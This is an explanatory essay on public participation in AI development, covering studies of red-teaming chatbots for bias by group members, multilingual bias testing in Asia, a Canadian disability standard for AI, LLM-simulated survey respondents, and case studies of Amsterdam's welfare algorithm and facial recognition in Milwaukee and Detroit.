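Developers can ask members of a group to look for chatbot responses that insult the group, to judge such responses, or both. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested the two roles separately at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. They used a form of red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a model, each an attempt to make it break one rule in a content policy. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group by race, gender or both. Members of that group made half of these attempts.

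Two raters then judged each conversation on a four-point scale and gave their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another verdict. The raters usually belonged to the group concerned, but Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from people outside it for comparison.

| Rule | Members of the group who saw a violation | Outsiders who saw a violation |
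|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both together | 45% | 39% |

The difference was statistically significant for hate speech and for both rules together, but not for stereotypes alone. Weidinger and colleagues give the last figure for outsiders as 30 per cent in their text, but 39 per cent fits the separate results much better. The gap is therefore probably about 6 percentage points, which is not large but is worth knowing about.

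In their written reasons, members of the group more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive a user had said. A developer who used only one kind of rater would miss some of the problems the other noticed.

Whether testers belonged to the group made no significant difference to how well they found faults. This result differs from the sampling arithmetic, in which five testers from the group did far better than 20 random ones, because the faults are of different kinds. A sighted tester won't encounter a fault that appears only with a screen reader, whereas most people know the common stereotypes about women and can check whether a model repeats them. Matching testers to the group should matter most when a fault depends on a person's equipment, language or circumstances.

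The study was conducted only in English and covered only race and gender, and Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted. As in *Gender Shades*, the combination of race and gender mattered. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, though neither trait made a significant difference by itself.

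Weidinger and colleagues also compared the conversations in their study with ones that ordinary users had flagged as unsatisfactory. Users asked for advice or recommendations in 954 of the 3,165 flagged conversations, but testers did so in only 52 of the study's 3,976. The testers were looking for prejudice, as instructed, so they seldom came across the problems that most often annoyed users.

### Speakers of less-used languages

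Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, organised a test of cultural bias in Asian languages in late 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine countries, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online. They tested four language models in English and in their own languages. The organisers told them to behave like ordinary users and avoid technical tricks.

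The specialists first decided which prejudices mattered in their countries. Indian specialists ranked caste first. Vietnamese participants were concerned about prejudice against the young, because age commands respect there. Specialists from five of the nine countries prioritized regional prejudice, such as the belief that people from one province are stingy. The usual American benchmark for social bias has nine categories but doesn't cover caste or region, so a developer could do well on it and still not know how their model handles either.

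In the Singapore round, participants flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In the online round, annotators accepted 1,887 of 3,104 flagged replies, a similar rate of about three in five. In Singapore, 86 per cent of the accepted cases took only one request, which suggests that people could encounter such replies in everyday use.

Of the accepted cases in that round, 69.4 per cent were in regional languages and the rest were in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but cautions that participants' skill in each language also influenced the result. This share of successes is weaker evidence than a success rate would be, because people may have tried more often in their own language. Participants also put different requests to different models, so the results cannot be used to rank the models.

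Judging the replies proved harder than collecting them. In the Singapore round, each country had one annotator who knew the regional language, and annotators had to label each reply harmful or not harmful. In one case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as too narrow, but IMDA notes that many people in India look for a partner from their own region. In other cases, participants asked a model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked the one they mentioned first. Asking again with the order reversed would show whether it had.

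Models also sometimes answered in the wrong language or mixed several, and some developers did not make clear which languages their models handled well. An applicant who writes her CV in Malay needs to know whether a model handles Malay well before she trusts it to summarise her CV.

A vendor should have at least two annotators for each less-used language, so they can compare judgments on borderline cases. It should also ask testers to bring CVs they have written themselves. An English CV translated into Thai keeps English conventions about what to mention and in what order, so software may handle it well but fail with real Thai CVs.

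Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom have since led a joint exercise to improve tests across languages, described in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports a new round in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications for data leaks.

### Testing with disabled people

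Accessibility Standards Canada published a national standard on AI and disability, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 3 December 2025. People who had faced barriers created by AI helped to write it, according to OCAD U, the Toronto university whose Inclusive Design Research Centre provided the committee's chair, Jutta Treviranus. The standard is much more specific about testing than the frameworks compared earlier.

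Before an organisation uses an AI system that directly or indirectly affects disabled people, it must have disabled people or their organisations test whether the system is accessible, and pay them fairly. This applies whether the organisation builds, buys or adapts the system. A buyer must also involve them in assessing the system's impact, and have neutral experts verify that the system meets the criteria before completing the purchase. The organisation must report the system's performance separately for disabled people, and stop using the system if it no longer meets the criteria.

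Like IEEE 7000, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. If an employer required it in a contract with a ranking-software vendor, the vendor could no longer count a check by its own staff as a test by disabled people.

Results for disabled people as a single group can still mislead. Suppose a vendor tests its software with 200 disabled applicants, ten of whom use screen readers. It fails for eight of those ten and for ten of the other 190. The failure rate for the whole group is 9 per cent, but for screen-reader users it is 80 per cent. Breaking the results down further may reveal who people are if a category contains only two or three of them. Accessibility Standards Canada warns that data on disability is often distinctive enough to identify someone. The vendor could publish a description of the fault without the exact count.

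More data does not always solve the problem either. The standard defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and notes that proportional representation in the data cannot fix it. If one applicant in 10,000 types with an eye-tracking device, a proportional dataset of 100,000 applicants contains ten such people. A model that treats slow typing as a sign of low ability may misjudge all ten and still be right about most applicants.

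For this reason, the standard requires more than successful testing. Disabled people must be able to refuse an AI-assisted decision and get an equivalent alternative that is no slower or less convenient. In one of the standard's examples, exam software that watches candidates through a camera may react to a blind candidate's eye movements, so she must be able to ask for a human supervisor without penalty. Organisations must also keep a public register of harms and complaints, which can reveal faults too rare for any affordable number of testers to encounter.

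These requirements would make some AI systems less attractive to buy. An employer saves less money by using hiring software if it has to keep human recruiters available for anyone who declines the software. Employers with few applicants may decide that the software isn't worth buying, which seems acceptable if it could not treat disabled applicants fairly.

### Language models as simulated participants

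Recruiting people for tests is slow and expensive, so some researchers and companies ask a language model to play a user instead. A developer might tell a model to answer as a 60-year-old woman with impaired vision, and repeat this for a thousand invented people in an afternoon.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared answers from models standing in for people with answers from 3,200 people. They tested four models from 2023 on 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they collected 100 answers per question from each model and 100 from people with that identity. They also asked people outside each group to answer as they imagined a member would.

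The models' answers were often more like outsiders' imitations of a group than like the group's own answers. The researchers applied six measures of similarity to four models, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity. When the question was what it is like to have a certain identity in America, the answers from simulated people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and gave an opinion on immigration, its answer included a remark about not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Blind people have views on immigration that have nothing to do with their sight, but a sighted person might imagine them bringing it up.

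Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Text on the internet rarely includes information about who wrote it, so a passage containing the words "blind person" may well come from someone who isn't blind.

The other problem is flattening, meaning that the models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. Simulated non-binary people kept mentioning that others ignored their pronouns, while real non-binary people described more varied experiences, including using more than one set of pronouns. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so it tends to give the typical answer repeatedly.

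Flattening is a serious defect in user testing because the least typical person may be the one who finds the fault. It also breaks the sampling formula's assumption that testers are independent. A thousand simulated testers that come from one model and share its blind spots may reveal little more than one tester would, so treating their results as independent would overstate the precision of the estimate.

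The researchers tried some remedies, such as raising the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more random. This added variety, but GPT-4 started to write nonsense before it matched the range of human answers. Giving the model a name that Americans associate with a certain group, instead of a label such as "Black woman", often brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real people. When the goal was only to get varied answers, invented characters with hobbies and pets worked at least as well as demographic labels in most of the models.

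All four models are now old, and current ones are far more capable. Wang and colleagues expected newer models to have the same limitations if developers trained them in the same way, but they made no claim about other kinds of training. Later evidence still shows a gap between simulated and real respondents. *Synthia* (2025) compares human answers to two surveys with those of simulated respondents, some of them based on people's social media posts. On a distance measure where 0 means identical distributions of answers, the simulated groups scored between 0.34 and 0.49, compared with human benchmarks of 0.06 and 0.08. Simulated respondents were also much less consistent across related questions than real people.

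A developer who wants to simulate participants with a model should first compare its answers with those of real people from each group. *SimBench* (2025) allows this comparison for safety judgments because it includes the 990 conversations from *DICES* and groups the human ratings by country, age, gender and education. A good match would justify some trust in simulated ratings of similar conversations, but it would not show that the model can predict how a blind applicant would use an upload form.

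Wang and colleagues accept simulation in some cases, such as pilot studies or when the material would distress human participants. They found the least misportrayal in narrow rating tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive. For ranking software, a model could suggest test cases, and an AI agent could check the form for unlabeled buttons after every update. These checks are cheap and leave more of the testers' paid time for problems nobody anticipated.

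## What developers do, and what becomes of the input

Commercial AI developers most often involve outsiders through testing, usually after deciding what a system is for. The fullest evidence comes from *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, in which Emma Kallina, Thomas Bohné and Jatinder Singh compared the hopes expressed in official guidance with what practitioners say they do.

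### What guidance promises

Kallina, Bohné and Singh read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations: 11 multi-stakeholder bodies such as the Partnership on AI, 8 intergovernmental bodies, 4 civil society organisations and 6 governmental ones. They left out companies' guidance so they could compare non-commercial aims with commercial practice. They grouped the documents' many reasons for involving stakeholders into five benefits. After questioning practitioners, they estimated how much current practice contributes to each benefit.

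| Expected benefit | Organisations that mention it, of 29 | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Giving affected people more power over decisions | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which a system will operate | 26 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
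| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, for a limited range of people |

The estimates are based on judgment rather than measurement. The first row is the most surprising because 26 organisations hope to shift power to affected people, yet the frameworks compared earlier rarely let those people decide anything.

### What practitioners report

The survey covered 130 people who work on AI. For most questions, they answered about one system they had worked on, which made it harder to describe good intentions instead of what they had actually done. Ten of them also gave interviews of about an hour.

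Of the 130, 58 per cent had involved typical users and 23 per cent had involved outside specialists in the subject. Only 11 per cent had involved affected non-users, although 32 per cent said their system affected such people. Only 4 per cent had involved the general public, although 28 per cent said their system affected it.

Among developers whose systems affected non-users, the share who had involved them is lower than the apparent figure of about a third, because some of the 11 per cent did not expect their system to affect non-users. The detailed results in Kallina and colleagues' study allow a stricter count.

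| Group | Practitioners who expected their system to affect the group | Of these, how many involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 97 | 60 (62%) |
| Affected non-users | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| General public | 37 | 3 (8%) |

Among the other 88 practitioners, who expected no effect on non-users, 9 per cent had involved any non-users. The difference between 14 and 9 per cent was not statistically significant, and Kallina and colleagues conclude that whether a system affects people has no bearing on whether developers involve them. The groups are too small to support that conclusion, since the data are compatible with involvement being anywhere from 7 percentage points lower to 17 points higher among those who expected an effect. The data do show that most developers who expected to affect non-users had not involved any.

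The most common methods were testing prototypes (42 per cent) and testing usability (41 per cent). Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came late. None had worked out a system's aims with users or affected non-users, though three had asked outsiders whether an aim set by management was worth pursuing. In the hiring example, an applicant who tests a finished form can say that the upload button is hard to find, but it is too late for her to argue that the software shouldn't score career gaps.

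The practitioners' motives help explain this. The most common was understanding stakeholders' needs (58 per cent), followed by understanding their concerns and making the system easier to use. Only 11 per cent wanted to give affected people some control. Legal requirements motivated 28 per cent, who on average ranked them second in importance among their reasons.

The sample has clear limits. Kallina and colleagues found 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a paid survey platform that could not filter for AI practitioners directly, and the rest mainly through their own online networks. Men made up 82 per cent, 84 per cent lived in Europe, and about 78 per cent had worked on AI for three years or less. The invitation also mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it, which would make practice look better than it is.

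### Research projects and commercial laboratories

Delgado and colleagues' review of 80 research papers found that even projects that researchers called participatory gave people a limited say. Every project let people influence the user interface, but only eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 did so only once.

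None of the 80 papers describes a project that let participants rule out AI. This is partly because Delgado and colleagues chose papers about AI systems, and a team that gave up on AI after listening to people would have had no system to write about. But their 12 interviews with authors suggest that participants seldom had the option anyway, and that discussions were usually about how to use AI rather than whether to use it. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this better than nothing.

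Groves and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners in commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts in 2022 and early 2023. Between them, they named 19 methods of participation, but described their use as occasional and improvised. Consultation was the most common method, and it often meant talking to specialists in law, education or health instead of the public. One practitioner said that the public "doesn't meaningfully participate" at their company.

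Groves and colleagues may have missed some projects because they interviewed few people, some of whom avoided details for fear of revealing commercial secrets. The interviews also predate most of the company exercises on model behaviour described earlier.

### Why practice departs from guidance

A lack of money or time can stop a university team from involving stakeholders. Researchers told Delgado and colleagues that grants run out, student projects last one semester, and universities reward quick publication over long relationships with a community. Cost is a weaker excuse for a large company. On the figures given earlier, three panels of five people would cost about $15,000, which is little for a vendor with large employers as customers.

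A practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the goal of a product team is "to ship product", and consultation can delay that. If a vendor spends two months finding job applicants to consult, a rival may release its software first. Testing late in development fits the schedule better because the team already has something to show, but by then it can make only small changes.

The specialists laboratories consult usually sign non-disclosure agreements, and at one large company the results become company property. A disability organisation could hardly accept such terms, because they would prevent it from telling its members what it had heard or said. Practitioners also feared criticism if they published an imperfect exercise. As a result, companies learn little from one another about what works.

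**Commercial conflict.** Eight of the ten people interviewed by Kallina and colleagues said that what stakeholders wanted could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven mentioned conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management cared about bad press. He also felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". A vendor of ranking software faces the same conflict if applicants ask for a person to read every CV, because that would remove the saving it sells to employers. This is the most serious of the barriers because more money or time for consultation would not remove it.

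A framework that tells a company to "engage stakeholders" doesn't specify who in the company should do it. Some of the laboratory staff did not know whether the job belonged to user researchers or policy teams, and those who wanted to do it often worked far from the product. The word "stakeholder" also causes confusion, because software firms mostly use it to mean customers and users. They have involved these groups for decades, so a manager can honestly reply that the company already engages stakeholders. Kallina and colleagues propose separate terms. "Participatory development" would have to include affected non-users and groups at particular risk, while asking a human rights lawyer would count only as "expert involvement".

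One of the laboratory practitioners pointed out that a general-purpose model, unlike a medical device, has no specific intended use. Its developer cannot invite job applicants to discuss CV ranking without knowing that anyone will use the model for this. The vendor that builds ranking software on the model does know, but it may be unable to change how the model was trained. In a summary of their review, Delgado and colleagues therefore separate participation in designing an application from participation in designing the underlying model, and leave open how much people could contribute to the second. The vendor is in the best position to consult applicants, but it also needs someone at the model's developer to accept and answer its reports of faults in the model itself.

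### Intermediaries

Engineers often learn affected people's views second-hand. Delgado and colleagues found three kinds of substitute: people the team considers typical of a group, design specialists who speak for users, and models trained on people's votes. These models save participants from voting on every new case, but they keep applying old preferences after people have changed their minds.

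Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people who influence AI without a direct relationship to a particular system: researchers, developers, activists and data workers. The paper describes three steps to meaningful participation, each dependent on the one before. People must know what is going on, be able to agree or refuse, and be able to affect the outcome. Well-meaning practitioners act as brokers who try to secure all three for other people.

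A broker can do this in a workshop with 20 volunteers, who can ask questions before they sign a consent form. It is much harder to do for the people whose old CVs trained the ranking software, because there may be a million of them and most will not know that the vendor has their CVs. Ajmani and colleagues doubt that broad terms of service can produce real consent, and the third step is impossible without it.

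### Public bodies

A public body has no product to sell, so one of the main barriers should be lower. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examined 22 documents about three American public systems and found that other barriers remain.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores the risk to a child when someone reports suspected maltreatment to a hotline. The county called community engagement "a priority" and counted six meetings about the project. An evaluation listed the people the county had engaged, including agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no record in any of the documents of participation by families with data in the system, though parents from such families may have attended without being recorded.

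Pandey and Saxena call the underlying problem the "legibility trap". An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it sets the categories before anyone speaks. The objections that would restrict the agency most, such as a demand not to use the system at all, fit none of them. Allegheny County, for instance, recorded questions about whether the tool would collect new data but had no category for the objection that it treats poverty as a sign of danger to children.

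### How to trace influence

Input has influence if the decision would have been different without it. Attendance figures don't measure this. A change that follows a consultation doesn't prove influence either, as the UNESCO and EU drafts showed. Nobody can repeat the decision without the input, but three kinds of record help to show whether it had influence.

A **commitment made beforehand** states the current plan, which parts of it are open to change, who will decide and by when. If a vendor publishes its ranking criteria before it meets applicants, anyone can compare them with the final version. A cynical vendor could plant a bad criterion in the draft so it could remove it later, but this would be harder if it also had to publish earlier versions.

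A **log of feedback and response** connects each comment to a decision. An entry might read, "Timed test ends before a screen reader has finished. Accepted. Extra time from version 2.3." *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes ParticipAIte, a database meant to help practitioners document participatory work, such as recruitment, in a standard way. Standard records would make projects easier to compare but could also worsen the legibility trap. The log should therefore include comments such as "do not rank people by software", with a reply, even if the vendor considers them out of scope.

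Critics can challenge a refusal more easily when the reasons for it are published. If a vendor refuses to give applicants extra time because "it would cost too much", a disability organisation can ask for the figures. The panellists on automated driving never received published reasons.

#### A welfare algorithm in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's attempt to build Smart Check, an algorithm for welfare applications, shows why stakeholder consultation, expert panels and diverse user testing are all useful. Smart Check picked out applications that officials should investigate. In late 2021 the city presented it to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

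According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city website, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the algorithm used too much personal data for the few irregularities it would find, and that the city lacked democratic control over its algorithms. The developers removed potentially discriminatory variables and continued the project. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, also credits the council with getting age removed and the number of variables reduced.

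Its influence on the decision to stop is much harder to establish. The first version, tested in May 2022, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers adjusted the training data, and the city ran a pilot on real applications from April to August 2023. In its evaluation, the city found fewer false alarms than under the old method but could not determine whether the algorithm discriminated. In November 2023 an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, recommended ending the project, and the responsible alderman ended it that month because he could not rule out discrimination. The city council later agreed.

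The alderman's reason resembles the Participation Council's first objection, and openresearch.amsterdam concludes that the politicians' concerns "reflected" the council's. But the inconclusive test and de Zwart's advice came much closer in time to the decision. If the city had given a point-by-point response in 2022 to the council's advice to stop, and returned to that response in 2023, outsiders could tell whether the old advice still counted. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use and includes three impact assessments, more than most governments publish about an abandoned system.

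### Facial recognition in two cities

Police in Milwaukee and Detroit wanted facial recognition software, which compares faces in surveillance footage with a database of photographs. Residents of both cities objected, but only Milwaukee's police stopped using it.

#### Milwaukee

In April 2025, Milwaukee's police told the city's civilian Fire and Police Commission that they wanted to obtain facial recognition software from the company Biometrica in exchange for 2.5 million booking photos. For the previous two or three years, they had been asking other forces to run searches for them. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that 11 members of the city's Common Council wrote to the police chief in May 2025 to oppose the technology, and that the Equal Rights Commission voted unanimously against it.

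More than 60 residents attended a hearing of Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission on 5 February 2026 that lasted about five hours, according to Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). A commissioner asked whether the police were still using facial recognition, and an inspector said they were, "as needed". The police had no internal procedure for it. The next day the police department banned the technology and dropped the planned purchase. Its statement first mentioned feedback from the community and the commission, and added that "public trust is far more valuable" than the tool.

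The evidence that residents influenced the decision is unusually good. The police's plan was public, the ban came within a day of the hearing, and the published reason matches what residents had said. The department still believed in the technology, so it had no obvious motive of its own to stop that week.

It is less clear whether the residents' arguments persuaded anyone. According to FOX6 News' *MPD details facial recognition technology plans; concerns persist*, the chief sets police policy, but the Common Council can reject it with 10 of 15 votes. Eleven members had signed the letter nine months earlier. Jeramey Jannene, a local reporter, wrote that the commission was also discussing an order to stop, although a state law had already taken away its power over police policy. The chief may have given up facial recognition voluntarily because he expected to lose it anyway. If so, residents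 still influenced the decision, but through politicians who could vote on it.

The county sheriff dropped a preliminary agreement with Biometrica at about the same time. A member of the sheriff's advisory board told Morales and Gutierrez that what had happened was "kind of a mystery" to him. Public pressure may well have contributed to that decision too, but the sheriff's office published no reason, so nobody outside it can know.

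The police promised to keep the ban on facial recognition only until the city had a formal policy, and the chief has suggested that the technology will return. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reported in September that the police were no longer using it, though cases involving earlier searches were still in the courts.

#### Detroit

Detroit's police bought their software in 2017 under a contract signed without public input or the city council's approval. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was opposing it at one council hearing after another, but on 29 September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract.

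Pandey and Saxena compare two statements from that day. Tawana Petty, an organiser, said the city was using racially biased technology against Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. He did not reply to her point, though he could and should have, because if the software misidentifies Black people more often, some victims will see the wrong person arrested.

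Pandey and Saxena take the exchange from a radio station's report, which may have left out other parts of the debate, such as another councillor's reply to Petty. But the hearings clearly produced a record of opposition and no change to the contract.

In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena describe it as a direct response to the years of organising, so the campaign influenced a later decision, though it failed to stop the system it opposed. Petty, who described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning, criticised the ordinance because it lets the police act without approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police define themselves.

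Several differences could explain why Milwaukee's residents succeeded. Their police had not yet signed a contract, while Detroit's had used the technology for three years. Most of Milwaukee's council had already publicly opposed it. Campaigners in 2026 could also point to wrongful arrests in Detroit, including Robert Williams's, who spent 30 hours in jail after a false match. Comparing two cities is not enough to establish which difference mattered most, but none of them concerns how well the hearings were run.

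### Proposed remedies and the objections

#### Legal duties

Kallina and colleagues want the law to require an impact assessment at the start of development, in which developers report how they agreed on the system's aims with affected communities. Consultation would then happen when it can change the most. Their survey gives weak evidence that legal pressure works. Of 58 practitioners whose systems were for regulated industries, 10 had involved affected non-users, compared with 3 of 62 in other industries. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made, and regulated industries also differ from others in ways besides regulation.

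The main objection is that legislators leave gaps, as Detroit's did. Oakland, California, has a stronger rule. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested.

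Pandey and Saxena still consider Oakland the best of their three cases. They attribute its partial success to four conditions:

- the law provides for a binding refusal before any particular consultation begins;
- the reviewing body is independent of the agency it reviews;
- the agency has to justify the system, so residents do not have to prove it harmful;
- the agency must account for its use of the system every year.

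They treat these as necessary for real accountability. Milwaukee's police stopped without an ordinance like Oakland's, which suggests that political pressure can sometimes have the same effect. But a police chief can lift a ban he imposed himself, so a legal duty is still worth having, provided that someone outside the agency decides what counts as an emergency and any exception soon expires.

#### Conditions in contracts

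A city can also write participation requirements into its contracts for buying AI. *The urban right to AI* suggests that contracts specify whom the supplier must recruit, how it should run the sessions and what it must pay participants. The city needs no new law for this, and it can refuse to pay a supplier that doesn't meet the requirements. But this approach depends on the buyer wanting participation, and few private employers have a commercial reason to want it.

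#### Audits of the process

An auditor could check whether a developer consulted people before or after making the important decisions, compare its consultation log with successive versions of the product, and ask some participants whether the log is accurate. These checks would expose the crudest participation-washing, such as a survey sent after the contract was signed.

Pandey and Saxena object that developers who keep better records can filter out the same comments more efficiently. If a developer logs 40 comments and 40 replies but leaves out a forty-first comment that called for it to abandon the product, an auditor who reads the log will be satisfied. Pandey and Saxena recommend requiring public agencies to publish dissenting testimony and demands not to deploy a system. Auditors could also interview people who refused to take part or walked out. The auditors would need to be paid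 by someone other than the developer, since an auditor it hires has a reason to accept its log as complete.

#### Funding for civil society

Pandey and Saxena also want public money for independent community review. Oakland's commissioners, for example, are unpaid, and a volunteer with a full-time job cannot spend weeks pursuing a police department for documents, as one paid investigator could.

Critics may come to depend on public money, just as they may on fees from vendors. In 2024 Amsterdam ended its Participation Council, which had given the city unwelcome advice. The city's account gives no reason, and there may have been a good one, but a government can end an advisory body just as Google did. A levy on vendors, paid into a fund with its own board and grants lasting several years, would offer more protection. Most job applicants belong to no organisation that speaks for them, so the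 board would have to choose which organisations do.
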